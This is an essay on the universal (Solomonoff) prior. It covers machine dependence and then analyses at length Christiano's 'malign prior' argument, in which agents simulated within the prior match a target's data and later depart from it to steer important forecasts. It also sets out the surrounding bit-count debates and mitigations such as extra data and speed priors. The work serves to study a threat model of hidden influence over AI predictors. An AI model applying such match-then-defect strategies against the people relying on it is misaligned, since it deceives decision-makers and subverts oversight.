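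Those 352 bits are more than three times the 111 bits that Hutter needed to locate one person in the visible universe. This is an easy case, because the dialect already contains ordinary Python. Two unrelated languages require an interpreter, and even a very compact one of 1,000 bytes takes 8,000 bits, or 72 times Hutter's figure. The claim that one observer is 20 bits easier to find than another therefore means little until someone has chosen the machine.

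The size of the constant is generally unknown, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out, and for some machines no such constant exists. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a universal machine that accepts programs only as a row of ones, where the number of ones identifies the program. An ordinary 20-bit program can then take a million ones or more. The invariance theorem applies only to machines that can run each other's programs after a prefix of fixed length.

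### The Game of Life in 6 bytes or 96

Xu reports Game of Life programs of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes, depending on the language. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that could lead to intelligent life and 2 bytes for the output channel.

| Life program | Total with pattern and channel | Weight relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bytes | 128 bits | 1 |
| 32 bytes | 336 bits | 2^(−208) |
| 39 bytes | 392 bits | 2^(−264) |
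| 96 bytes | 848 bits | 2^(−720) |

The 6-byte and 96-byte figures differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, so the weights differ by a factor of 2^720, about 5.5 × 10^216. By comparison, the pattern and the channel together take only 80 bits. Xu uses the 6-byte figure because agents in Life could concentrate on machines on which their universe has a short program.

The 720 bits compare programs that people happen to have found, and shorter ones may exist, so the figure does not measure the constant between two machines. code.golf's *Game of Life*, a puzzle on a site for programming contests, allows a fairer comparison because every entry must do the same task, printing the next state of a 32-by-32 grid. One contestant's best entry on code.golf's *Game of Life in GolfScript in Bytes* has 71 bytes, and one contestant's best on code.golf's *Game of Life in Python in Bytes* has 143, a gap of 576 bits.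 But the Python contestant's longest entry had 324 bytes, so rewriting the program in the same language saved 1,448 bits.

The length of the Life program doesn't affect the ranking of two channels that both read it, but it matters when Life is compared with another universe or with a plain list of the data.

### Looking for a natural machine

V looks contrived, and a principled way to rule out such machines would help. One proposal is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes, this just moves the choice to the reference machine.

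Müller tried to weight universal machines by how easily other machines can emulate them. He imagined a random walk that starts at one universal machine and uses random bits to move to other machines that it can emulate. Each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spends there, which should be small for contrived machines because they are hard to emulate. But these shares never stabilize. Müller constructed a sequence of machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that rises towards one along the sequence, so the walk may follow it forever, which he compares to a computer virus.

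Müller also gave a more general reason for the failure. If we relabel a universal machine's output strings by any computable one-to-one rule, such as swapping 0 and 1, we get another universal machine, and nothing in the walk favours the original labels. Someone still has to decide how to read the output tape, as with a simulated universe. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail. But swapping 0 and 1 takes only a few bits, so his argument doesn't show that the constant has to be large.

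Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior on the machines and obtains the same class of priors as before. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) settles for a convention in which everyone agrees on a machine that stands out as an obvious choice. If several machines stand out, the agreed machine can contain interpreters for all of them and use a short pointer to select one. With four machines, the pointer takes two bits. This keeps the constants small for people who accept the convention, but it gives no reason to think the universes themselves favour that machine.

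### Replacing the fair coin

A program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length because fair coin flips fill the input tape. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, studied the effect of using other sources of random bits. The source can be any computable measure that gives every single infinite sequence probability zero. A measure is computable if an algorithm can calculate the probability of every string to any desired accuracy. A coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten is one such source.

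With this coin, a program of a hundred ones has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, while a program of ten zeros has a probability of 1 in ten billion. Long programs can therefore outweigh short ones. Sterkenburg proved that the biased coin still produces exactly the same class of priors as a fair coin. For every universal machine fed by a fair coin, there is one fed by the biased coin that gives each string the same probability as the first machine does, and the reverse also holds. His only further condition is that the source must give positive probability to the code of every machine that the universal machine runs.

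In the proof, Sterkenburg writes the prior as a mixture of hypotheses, with each machine's code now weighted by its probability under the chosen coin. The mixture still gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class that makes up ξ, which is enough to make the prior universal.

Two common justifications of the prior, indifference between input tapes and Occam's razor, rely on the fair coin. According to Sterkenburg, the theorem undermines both to the extent that they rely on it, because the fair coin appears in only one way of writing the definition.

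The theorem leaves some preference for simple data. Under each prior in the class, the probability of n zeros never falls below a fixed positive level, while the average probability of an n-bit string is at most 2^(−n). But the theorem undermines the idea that program length is the true measure of a universe's simplicity. The prior determines a string's probability, but the share of that probability that comes from a particular universe and channel depends on how one writes the prior as a sum.

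### An argument against universality

In his draft chapter of March 2026, Sterkenburg argues that there can be no universal prediction method. He starts from two requirements that go back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The method should eventually learn every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. No method meets both, because given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by repeatedly calculating its forecast and choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

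M seems to avoid this problem because an algorithm can only approach M(x) from below. But M's forecasts are ratios of the form M(x1)/M(x), and Sterkenburg shows that no algorithm can approach all of these from below. If one could, we could print ones until the algorithm's estimate of the forecast for another 1 passed one half, then print a 0 and repeat. This sequence would be computable, but M would favour the wrong bit before each of its infinitely many 0s. That contradicts the guarantee that M learns every computable sequence.

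Defenders could say that M is the best available compromise between the two requirements. Sterkenburg replies that we could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts. His conclusion is about methods of prediction, so someone who only wants to define the weight of a universe can accept a prior that nobody can compute, but they still have to choose a machine.

The draft also reports another philosopher's dilemma, which is that two defenses of the universal prior don't work together. Defenders answer objections to the choice of machine by saying that priors based on different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that the prior is incomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations. But for every computable approximation, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence whose first n bits have a probability of at most 2^(−n). That approximation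 therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of zero, while another may give it a positive probability. Two such approximations may never converge, even on data from a computable source.

Defenders can therefore either keep convergence with a prior that nobody can compute, or use a computable approximation and accept that the choice of machine may matter forever. They could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but this would exclude some computable patterns before any data were seen. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and finite limit on the calculation.

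### When data outweigh the constant

Defenders of the universal prior have a good reply when there is plenty of data and nobody needs to compute the prior exactly. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine is a problem only for short strings. *Realism about the external world* makes a similar point with coins. If one coin is fair and another lands 1 with probability 51 per cent, a run of 10,000 ones is about 10^86 times as likely with the second coin, and this ratio keeps growing as the run gets longer. The ratio between the probabilities that two universal priors give the same string stays within fixed bounds, however long the string is.

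For a deterministic computable sequence, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* bounds the number of wrong predictions by the sequence's description length. Changing to a machine with an 8,000-bit interpreter therefore raises this bound by at most 8,000, however long the sequence is.

For this reason, some of the earlier results still hold after a change of machine. For example, in a deterministic universe, a long enough camera record still makes the universe program shorter than a plain list. With interpreters of 8,000 bits in each direction, a change of machine moves the break-even point by at most 16,000 bits, which is less than a thousandth of one uncompressed video frame. As the record gets longer past that point, the universe program's lead grows beyond any fixed constant, whereas channel A's lead over channel B stays at 20 bits.

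The machine has to be fixed before the data arrive. Sterkenburg notes that if someone chooses two machines after seeing a string, the ratio between the probabilities the machines give it can be anything. He also points out that even when both machines are fixed in advance, their forecasts fail to converge for some sequences. For data from a computable source, the forecasts converge with probability one.

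The defenders' reply fails when there is little data. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any short string and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. They propose putting prior knowledge, if necessary the whole of science, in front of the string so that the data are never short. This helps a scientist forecast an experiment, but it helps much less in the building with identical numbered rooms, because everything one occupant knows is equally true of the others.

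The reply also fails for universes that nobody can observe. Two universe programs may differ only in a region that the channel never reads, so that they print the same data forever. Each new bit has the same effect on both weights, so their ratio stays at the value set by the choice of machine. Adding all of science to the data makes no difference, since both programs print that as well. If someone claims that one such universe outweighs the other by a few hundred bits, a change of programming language could reverse the ranking.

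## Checking whether agents inside the universe can set the output

In most of the examples so far, a simulated universe prints whatever its law and starting state produce at the place the channel reads. Intelligent agents inside the universe could set the output if they worked out where the channel reads and controlled what was there. In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano argued that some agents would do so. He thought their universes might have most of the weight whenever somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision.

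To check this, we have to compare the length in bits of the agents' programs with that of the intended program, which is the one we would call the right explanation of the data. If the data is a camera's record, the intended program simulates our universe and reads the camera.

### Christiano's argument

An agent here is any being that has preferences and acts on them. The argument has six steps.

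1. Some universes with very short programs produce agents. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can simulate such universes. The agents spread, and after a long time they control most of their universe.
2. The agents study physics until they know their universe's law and starting state. They find that it has a short program on some universal machines, so anything a channel reads from it affects the prior on those machines.
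3. They list the ways to read bits from their universe and work out which take the fewest bits to describe. If a grid universe starts with a single live cell, for example, one of the simplest channels reads that cell.
4. They simulate other universes to find people who use the universal prior for important decisions, and they record the data these people give it.
5. They arrange for the cheap channels to read the same data. Their universe, combined with one of these channels, then fits the people's observations as well as the intended program does.
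6. When a decision comes up that the agents want to influence, they make the channel read something else. If their programs have most of the weight by then, the people's forecast follows the agents' choice.

Xu gives an example of a channel that we could control. Starting in 2100, it prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 otherwise. This channel takes too many bits to describe to have much weight, so agents would look for simpler ones. In the Game of Life, they might choose cells that were live at the start, and assume that the channel prints the cells' values without reversing them.

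The agents never find out whether the plan worked. Nobody has to run their universe, because the prior is a mathematical sum that includes their programs. Christiano was thinking of people who reason about the prior and act on their conclusions.

### Why the departure takes no extra bits

A program that prints a million correct bits and then a wrong one seems to need to be longer than one that stays correct. The program in an earlier section that prints coin flips and then switches to heads is longer because it has to encode when the switch happens.

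*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains why the agents' program is different. The program contains a law, a starting state and a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps", but no instruction to match anyone's data or to stop matching it. The agents make both decisions, which follow from the law and the starting state. Similarly, the program for the R-pentomino doesn't contain the number 1,103, although the pattern settles at that step.

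A reader of Christiano's post wasn't convinced, because both programs have to get the first million bits right and the agents' program seems to do something more. Christiano replied that the same reasoning fails for our own universe. Simulating the universe includes simulating the Earth in 1997, but the program for the universe can be shorter than any program for the Earth in 1997 alone.

We also can't shorten the agents' program by deleting the departure from the true data, since no separate part of the program produces it. A program without the departure could simulate the agents' universe and read the camera inside their simulation of ours. But it would have to specify where that simulated camera is, whereas the agents put their copy of the data in a place that is easy to specify.

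The departure does reduce the weight of the agents' programs indirectly, because not all agents will attempt it. If only one history in a thousand leads to an attempt, the others contribute nothing, and the programs lose 10 bits' worth of weight.

Christiano pointed out that agents could draw lots and attempt the plan with a probability of 1 per cent, which would reduce their expected use of resources a hundredfold and lose them less than 7 bits. The AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that drawing lots reduces the benefit as well, just as paying for shoes with a probability of 1 per cent gets you the shoes only 1 per cent of the time.

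But influence isn't proportional to weight. If the agents' programs have 1,000 times the weight of the intended program, they have 99.9 per cent of the total. With a hundredth of that weight, they would still have 10 times the intended program's weight, or 91 per cent of the total.

### Xu's estimate of the agents' program

Xu estimated the length of such a program for the Game of Life. A friend told him that the 6-byte Life program from the previous section contains closer to 4 bytes of information. The starting state adds 8 bytes (one bit for each cell in an 8-by-8 square) and the channel adds 2, for a total of 14 bytes, which he rounded to 16, or 128 bits. He considered anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits) reasonable.

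The least supported figure is the 8 bytes for the starting state. Xu assumed that some pattern in an 8-by-8 square leads to intelligent life. His evidence was that a pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, and that a pattern of twelve can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of Life with a slightly different law. Neither comes close to intelligence. A pattern can grow forever by repeatedly leaving behind the same few objects. An 8-by-8 square has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns, so one of them might do much more, but Xu doesn't name one and says he isn't an expert.

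If life needs a starting pattern designed cell by cell, specifying even a 100-by-100 square takes 10,000 bits, which is more than the top of Xu's range. A program could instead use few bits to fill a huge area with the digits of pi, and something that evolves might arise somewhere in it. But any agents that evolved would have to spread through the surrounding debris to reach the cell that the channel reads, and it isn't clear that anything in Life can do that.

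The figure for the law depends on the programming language, as the previous section showed. The 2-byte figure for the channel rests on the assumption that the agents can control one of the cells that are easiest to specify.

Christiano guessed that the agents might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the prior's weight, which corresponds to 20 or 30 bits. Xu's program has a much smaller weight of 2^(−128), or about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Part of this gap of roughly 100 bits may be because Christiano added up all the agents' universes and channels and left out programs that do nothing interesting, while Xu counted one program. Neither of them calculated how often simple universes produce agents.

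### Choosing whose data to match

The agents also have to choose a target, meaning a person or machine whose data they will match. If they choose by running a random program and copying its output, the chance that they copy our camera's data is about the same as the intended program's weight. Specifying their own universe and channel takes further bits, so in that case the program that simulates them must have less weight than the intended program.

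To do better, the agents have to ignore most of the possible targets. Each time they rule out half of them (by weight), every remaining target gains one bit. Xu suggests that perhaps only one universe in a million, or one in a billion, uses a version of the prior in which the agents' universe has a short program. Ignoring the rest gains 20 to 30 bits, which is often called the anthropic update. He also suggests that perhaps only one decision in a thousand is important, and ignoring the others gains another 10 bits. Xu says he is unsure of the first figure and calls the second conservative.

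We can now state the test. The agents' program has more weight than the intended program if

agents' universe + agents' channel + choice of target − bits saved < intended universe + camera channel,

where each term is a number of bits. An unselective choice of target takes as many bits as the whole right-hand side, so those terms cancel, leaving

agents' universe + agents' channel < bits saved.

With Xu's figures, the left side is 128 and the right side is between 30 and 40. His two factors therefore leave the agents about 90 to 100 bits short. Christiano once suggested, as an example, that one string in a quadrillion might be worth influencing, but that saves only 50 bits.

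However, the agents can be far more selective than this. Xu points out that many programs don't simulate a universe, many universes have no observers, and many observers never discover the universal prior or use it for anything important. He guesses that these conditions together amount to at least a megabyte of information, which would easily outweigh even his upper figure of 1,000 bytes.

But Xu is counting raw data, and a short program can produce a great deal of it, as the camera example in an earlier section showed. So a megabyte of data doesn't guarantee a saving of a megabyte. He admits that his reasoning may be backwards.

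Cole Wyeth's post *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) makes the saving easier to estimate. Wyeth compares the number of bits in the agents' laws of physics with the number needed to point to one predictor in our universe. The intended program must distinguish our camera from every other place a channel could read from, including the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The agents only consider places where somebody makes decisions, which removes most of the bits needed to specify the location. Wyeth thinks it is unclear which side needs fewer bits.

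We can try this comparison with numbers from earlier sections. Suppose the agents need as many bits as the intended program does to specify our laws of physics, so that they save only on the camera channel. That channel takes 111 bits for the location and d bits for decoding. If there are a trillion equally attractive targets in our universe, choosing one takes 40 bits. Adding 10 bits for the chance that the agents make an attempt, they need

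128 + 40 + 10 = 178 bits,

compared with 111 + d for the camera. They have more weight if d is greater than 67. It is hard to imagine decoding instructions that short, so the agents would win easily. With Xu's upper figure of 8,000 bits for their program, they would win only if d were greater than 7,939, or about a kilobyte. Nobody knows the true value of d, so either side could win.

Dai described a version of the argument that doesn't need an output channel that takes few bits to specify, in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Suppose the agents' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state, and the agents build a trillion physical replicas of our planet. A program for one replica contains the laws, the agents' starting state and a pointer to the replica. This program is about as long as the one for the real planet if the starting states and the pointers take equally many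 bits. Together, the replicas then have a trillion times the weight of the original, an advantage of 40 bits. The agents let each replica develop naturally until they want to interfere.

This advantage disappears if each replica takes 40 more bits to locate than the original, for example because the replicas are scattered over a much larger region. As with the copies of an observer discussed earlier, the number of replicas matters less than the share of channels that read a replica. Dai also has to assume that civilisations like ours fairly often go on to build such replicas.

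### Channels that agents can't control

Many of the simplest channels start reading at step 0, so by the time agents appear, the program has already printed a long string that they did not influence and that almost certainly doesn't match anyone's data. In our universe, many simple channels may also read places so far away that no signal from us can ever reach them.

According to Xu, Christiano replies that the intended program has the same problem. A channel for a camera's record needs bits to specify when to start, because it has to skip the billions of years before anyone built the camera. Only the difference between the two programs' bit counts matters. The agents' starting step may even take fewer bits to specify, because they can choose one with a very short description, such as 10^(10^100), while the camera's first day wasn't chosen to be easy to describe.

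Wyeth is less confident that late times can be specified in few bits, and credits the AI researcher Abram Demski with noticing the problem. Specifying an arbitrary step near 10^30 takes about 100 bits, nearly as many as Xu's whole program. Agents who last indefinitely can wait for a step that is easier to describe, but those who control their universe only for a limited period may not get one.

Xu's channel mostly avoids this difficulty because it reads at long intervals. If it reads a cell at step 0 and then every 10^100 steps, only the first reading happens before the agents exist. They can't change that bit, but if about half of their possible targets begin with it, they lose only about one bit of weight.

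A commenter on another post suggested a channel that waits for a particular pattern before it starts to print. The agents could then prepare for as long as they liked. But the pattern would have to be one that never arises by accident, and a pattern that rare may take many bits to describe.

Other simple channels read a cell at every step. Agents could hardly simulate the Earth fast enough to supply a new bit each time, but Xu notes that they could finish the simulation first, store the results and play them back at full speed. A harder problem is that it may be physically impossible to set a cell to any value they like at every step. In Life, the machinery that controls a cell is made of cells that obey the same law. If the agents can't control the fastest channels, they will use the simplest one they can control, and the extra bits needed to specify it will reduce their influence on the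 prior.

Another objection is that rival agents will cancel each other out. If many civilisations try to influence the same decision in different directions, each may expect to achieve nothing and give up. Xu replies that weights fall so quickly with program length that the simplest universe may outweigh all the others. Different agents may also care about different decisions.

Even 100 equally matched universes could avoid a stalemate if the agents in each made an attempt with a probability of 1 per cent. Each group could then expect a hundredth of the gains. The agents would all have to follow the same policy without being able to communicate, and Xu describes such ideas as weird.

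Cancelling out also wouldn't make the forecast accurate. Suppose the next bit is certain to be 1, but the agents' weight is split evenly between 0 and 1. If the agents have nearly all the weight, the forecast gives a 1 a probability of about 50 per cent, so the people relying on it don't get the right answer, even though no agent has got its way.

### Final states, full histories and single cells

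How much agents can control the output depends heavily on the channel. A single cell that the program reads at long intervals is the easiest to control. The agents can prepare for each reading, and it doesn't matter what the cell does in between or what its neighbours contain.

Agents inside the universe have almost no control over a full history, because so much of it is printed before they appear. A channel that skipped the early steps wouldn't help much. The agents could choose some features of a state, but the next state would still have to follow from it under the universe's law. A camera's record is very unlikely to be a sequence of states linked in this way.

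Printing only the final state avoids both problems because the output includes nothing from earlier steps, but the order of printing matters. Suppose the program prints the growing square from the earlier section row by row, starting at the top. Changes in Life spread by at most one cell per step, so agents who appear near the centre at step one billion can't affect roughly the top billion rows. If the program stops at step ten billion, those rows make up about the first 2 × 10^19 bits of output. If it instead prints the cells in a spiral from the centre, it starts with the cells that the agents can reach most easily.

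The agents also can't choose every cell of a final state freely. If they write their message in two-by-two blocks, as in the earlier section, a channel that prints every cell will print mostly the empty space around the blocks. To print only the message, the channel has to read one cell per tile, which takes a few more bits to specify.

If the program prints the universe's final state, the agents depart from the matching data at a place instead of a time. They write the matching data in the cells that the program prints first, and their own choice in the cells after those.

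### Can the agents know which channel is in use?

Cohen raised a more fundamental objection, that the agents can't tell which actions would lead the program to print which data, however intelligent they are. He considered a machine that simulates the agents' universe on its work tapes and writes the data on a separate output tape. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the agents can never observe what the program prints. For every machine that writes a 1 under some condition, there is an equally simple one that writes a 0 under that condition.

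He illustrated this with a machine that has ten internal states and reads one binary symbol from each of three tapes. It can therefore be in 80 situations, and in each one it writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing. This gives 3^80 possible output rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If the agents have no evidence about the rule, no strategy for guessing it can do better on average than 127 bits. These bits alone would double the length of Xu's program.

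Cohen also argued that agents who believed their universe was already printing useful data would have good reason not to interfere. Their universe must have matched the data so far without any effort from them, and departing from the data could lead whoever was running the simulation to stop it. Christiano replied that he meant channels that hadn't started printing, just as the intended program prints nothing until the camera exists.

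The symmetry between 0 and 1 does little to stop the agents from influencing the forecast. Suppose somebody's data so far are 0110 and the agents want the forecast for the next bit to be 1. They make their cell show 01101. A direct channel prints 01101, and a reversed channel prints 10010. The reversed channel is wrong from the first bit, so the data rule it out, and it can't push the forecast towards 0. The agents lose only the weight of the reversed channel, and the intended program loses the weight of its own reversed version in the same way.

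Christiano's main answer was that uncertainty about the output rule affects both sides, since only a tiny fraction of all possible rules print what a particular camera records. The agents can ignore the rules they cannot control and concentrate on the most probable of the rest. They can also try many rules at once, for example by arranging matter in clumps the size of stars, producing collisions of unprecedented energy or building enormous numbers of cameras. The outcome depends on whether the camera is a more probable channel than the best one the agents can control.

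Cohen's 127 bits measure the uncertainty about all rules together, not the probability of the most likely controllable rule or of the rule that reads the camera, so they don't settle this. Christiano thought the camera had two advantages. It exists earlier in history, and it has fewer other interesting things around it that a simple channel might pick out instead. He thought both effects were small compared with the advantage of deliberately building something easy to read. That seems plausible for a grid universe with one special cell, but neither he nor Cohen compared the two channels in any particular universe.

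### The same selection without agents

Cohen had another objection, which doesn't depend on what the agents know. Their advantage comes from considering only data that people use for important decisions. A program could make this selection directly by restricting the universal prior to such data. It would match our data as well as the agents do, but would never depart from the data. If this direct program is shorter than the agents' program, it outweighs theirs in the universal prior.

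Christiano doubted that the program would be shorter, because it has to describe the universal prior inside itself. Even a simple interpreter usually takes many more bits to specify than the simplest universes in the same language. Cohen replied that the agents have to construct the same prior, and that a universe which naturally produces this calculation may be no easier to specify than the calculation.

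Cohen then gave rough estimates in bits. The ranges are his 50 per cent intervals for what his best guess would be after an hour's thought.

| What has to happen | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents arise | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has printed nothing before they act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to match data from important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
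| They decide to depart from the data | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the agents | 96 | |
| Direct program without agents | 30 | 18–100 |

On his best guesses, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight. But if every figure for the agents were at the bottom of its range, their total would be 47 bits, which is well within the range for the direct program.

Christiano questioned several of Cohen's figures. Cohen assigned 20 bits to the two decisions together, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million would attempt the plan. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though defensible.

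He also thought the comparison was unfair to the agents. If one program can search universes for important decisions, another can search for signals that agents built to be found, and he expected signals to be easier to describe. After this exchange, Cohen lowered his figure from 40 bits to 25, and guessed that the two kinds of search differed by no more than 8 to 15 bits. They didn't agree on which program was shorter.

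### From some strings to the strings that matter

Vlad Mikulik's July 2018 clarification, listed in LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments*, separates the argument's basic claim from Christiano's stronger conclusion. The basic claim is that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who chooses to print the string is shorter than the program we would expect to produce it. The simulation program then contributes most of the string's probability.

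Mikulik considered two strings with the same beginning. One is important to some civilisation, and the other has a continuation that would normally take a very long program to produce. A reasoner with a short program can choose to print the second string, making it much more probable than it would otherwise be. Mikulik thought this very plausibly happened somewhere, because there are so many possible programs and strings. But this doesn't establish whether it happens to the data from any particular camera, or whether the second string becomes as probable as the first. He doubted that agents dominate the prior as a whole.

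A commenter objected that if a string is important enough to attract agents, the reason for its importance should provide a short description of the string that doesn't involve agents. This is close to Cohen's idea of a direct program. Christiano answered that a camera which a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. Both agreed that the result depended on the simplest way to pick out important strings.

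Mikulik mainly doubted that the agents would have a motive, since they have little reason to spend resources on influencing the true universal prior if they think nobody acts on it. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that agents in a computable universe can't simulate anyone who strictly uses the prior, because no algorithm can compute it. It is therefore unclear what it would mean for them to search for such people.

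The agents could look for people who use approximations or who reason about the prior in general terms, as Christiano intended. But they would have to predict what those people conclude, which may differ from what the prior implies. Christiano also acknowledged that the argument fails if no agents see a reason to act on such a connection between universes. Wyeth now takes the argument more seriously, but still guesses that such agents probably don't control the prior in practice.

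A reviewer of Xu's post thought the debate lacked the numbers that would decide it: how many universes with agents have programs below a given length, and how many people who use the prior live in universes with programs below some other length. The agents and the people who use the prior might even live in the same universes, since both need room for enormous computations.

These counts matter because agents who divide their attention equally among 2^k people need k bits to reach any one of them. Hutter's larger estimate for our own physics is 160,000 bits. There are 2^160,000 programs of that length, so k could be enormous if many of them contained people who use the prior, but it would be small if hardly any did. The reviewer asked for at least an attempt at a numerical estimate, and Xu's post doesn't contain one for either count.

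## Ways to weaken such agents' influence, and their limits

Without those counts, nobody can say whether the agents' programs outweigh the intended one, so several people have asked how to limit the damage if they do. The agents' advantage comes from the output channel. In the earlier example, the agents need 178 bits and the intended program needs 111 + d, so if d is 1,000, the agents need 933 fewer bits.

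### More data

One remedy is to give the predictor a lot of data before anyone relies on it. If the intended program takes 160,000 bits, including its channel, the error bound from the first section limits the total expected squared error to about 55,500, ignoring the constant. Each additional 1,000 bits in the camera's channel raises this limit by 347.

For deterministic data, we can also count the badly wrong forecasts, meaning those that give the true next bit a probability below one half. Each one at least halves the total remaining weight, as with the halting oracle in an earlier section, but the intended program keeps all of its weight. A lead of 933 bits therefore allows the agents at most 933 such forecasts, however long the data run. The agents could also act more cautiously, with programs holding a tenth of the remaining weight predicting a false bit each time. The forecast would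 then give the false bit a probability of 10 per cent, and the agents could do this about 6,100 times before losing their lead.

The bound doesn't limit when any of this happens. A program loses no weight while it matches the data, so agents can wait through any amount of training and still have their full lead when an important decision comes up.

In a review published with *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that enough data removes the problem. In the long run, no computable method predicts a computable world better than the universal prior. Agents who want to keep their influence forever must therefore always predict correctly, which leaves them no opportunity to use that influence. Wentworth added that nobody can work out how much data is enough.

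The weight of programs that match the data so far but will later depart from the true sequence shrinks to zero as the data grow. But it can shrink extremely slowly. Agents who wait until step 10^(10^100) to depart don't need a longer program, and training that stops before then doesn't reduce their weight.

The guarantee also requires a computable world. The universal prior isn't computable, so, as Wentworth pointed out, the guarantee fails in a world that contains a second such predictor or reacts to the first one's forecasts. For example, someone could use a copy of the predictor to learn its next forecast and then make the opposite happen. Every forecast would be wrong, and the error bound wouldn't apply. The guarantee also fails when a forecast makes itself come true, or when the predictor's forecasts guide actions that affect its later data. Wentworth expected a good general theory of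 predictors inside the worlds they predict to make the problem of agents go away on its own.

Christiano replied that the agents need only some important decisions that produce no feedback and the ability to recognise them. Suppose a government asks what would follow from each of two treaties, and then signs one. It never learns what the other would have done, so a false forecast about the rejected treaty doesn't reduce the agents' weight. The error bound doesn't cover this forecast either, because it adds up errors only over bits that arrive. Christiano agreed that the problem is unimportant if every important decision gets feedback and people have time to recover from a mistake.

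Wentworth answered that people can train the predictor on cases of that kind before the real decision, if they can tell which answer is right. But Christiano pointed out that they would also have to find the cases in which the agents would depart from the right answer. Otherwise, the first departure could be a catastrophe.

In the comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Dai concluded that data never reduce the simulations' combined weight relative to the real planet's, because the agents could stop each simulation some time after interfering with it and use the computer for a new one that has matched the planet so far. This can't be quite right, because the prior includes every channel from the start, even those that read simulations the agents will run much later. When a simulation stops matching the planet, its channels lose their weight and no new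 weight replaces it. New simulations let the agents spread these departures over more moments, but they don't change the limit on badly wrong forecasts.

Wyeth answered Dai by counting the moments at which agents might interfere. A simulation that departs at moment n needs about K(n) bits to specify n, and few moments have short descriptions. At most 2^20 moments (about a million) can be described in 20 bits or fewer, which is about 0.1% of the first billion. Wyeth expected the important moments to be among those with short descriptions, so they become rarer over time, and the predictor should eventually learn that nobody will interfere. He didn't think this settled the matter, because K(n) grows so slowly that the possibility of interference could affect decisions for many years.

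### Discounting slow programs

The universal prior does not penalize running time, so agents lose no weight for needing a very long time before their channel prints anything useful. Xu suggests that the speed prior, which does penalize running time, might reduce their weight.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied two priors of this kind. The one they introduced is

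S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

summed over the same minimal programs as M, where t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Each doubling of the running time costs a program one bit. They also showed that Schmidhuber's original speed prior equals, up to a constant factor,

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

Here every bit of the program counts twice, so the 111 bits that locate a camera cost as much as 222 bits.

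Under S_Kt, the agents can keep most of their lead. Suppose that our universe takes 2^500 steps to reach the camera's record, and that the agents' universe takes 2^700 because it has to simulate ours as well. With these illustrative numbers, the agents' lead falls by 200 bits, from 933 to 733. To cancel the lead, the agents' universe would have to run 2^933 times as long as ours. Xu also allows that a universe with very fast agents could still dominate.

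S_Fast doubles all the lengths, which roughly doubles the lead the agents get from their shorter program, before running time is counted. But large numbers of copies help less. If each of Dai's trillion replicas takes 40 more bits to locate than our planet, together they match our planet's weight under M. Under S_Fast, each has 2^(−80) of our planet's weight, and together they have only about 2^(−40) of it.

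Doubling the lengths also reduces the weight given to random data. The sampler that copies random bits from its tape contributes about 2^(−n) to any string of n bits under M, but only about 2^(−2n) under S_Fast. This is why Filan and colleagues could not prove a useful error bound for S_Fast when the data involve chance. They proved one for S_Kt, provided that an algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the data. Over n bits, a predictor that uses S_Kt then makes at most on the order of √(n log n) more errors than one that uses the source's true probabilities.

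The speed priors also lose the fixed limit on errors. For deterministic data, S_Kt gives at most |p| + log₂ t badly wrong forecasts by the halving argument, where p is the intended program and t is its running time so far. This limit rises by one each time the running time doubles. But if a program can print the data in polynomial time, the number of errors under either speed prior grows no faster than the logarithm of the data's length.

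Unlike M, both speed priors are computable, but the known methods are too slow to use. Approximating the priors to a given accuracy takes these methods exponential time for S_Fast and doubly exponential time for S_Kt. Filan and colleagues proved that neither prior can be approximated this way in polynomial time in general. The proof resembles Putnam's argument in an earlier section. If S_Kt could be approximated in polynomial time, a fast program could use it to produce a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. The predictor should make few errors on a sequence produced by a fast program, but it would be wrong at every step of this one.

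A time penalty may also miss slow programs that run inside fast ones. Xu reports an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger about programs that search for a good method of prediction and then use it. Restricting the search to fast methods may lengthen it so much that the total time increases. The fastest program overall may therefore use a method that wastes some time, and that time could go to something other than prediction.

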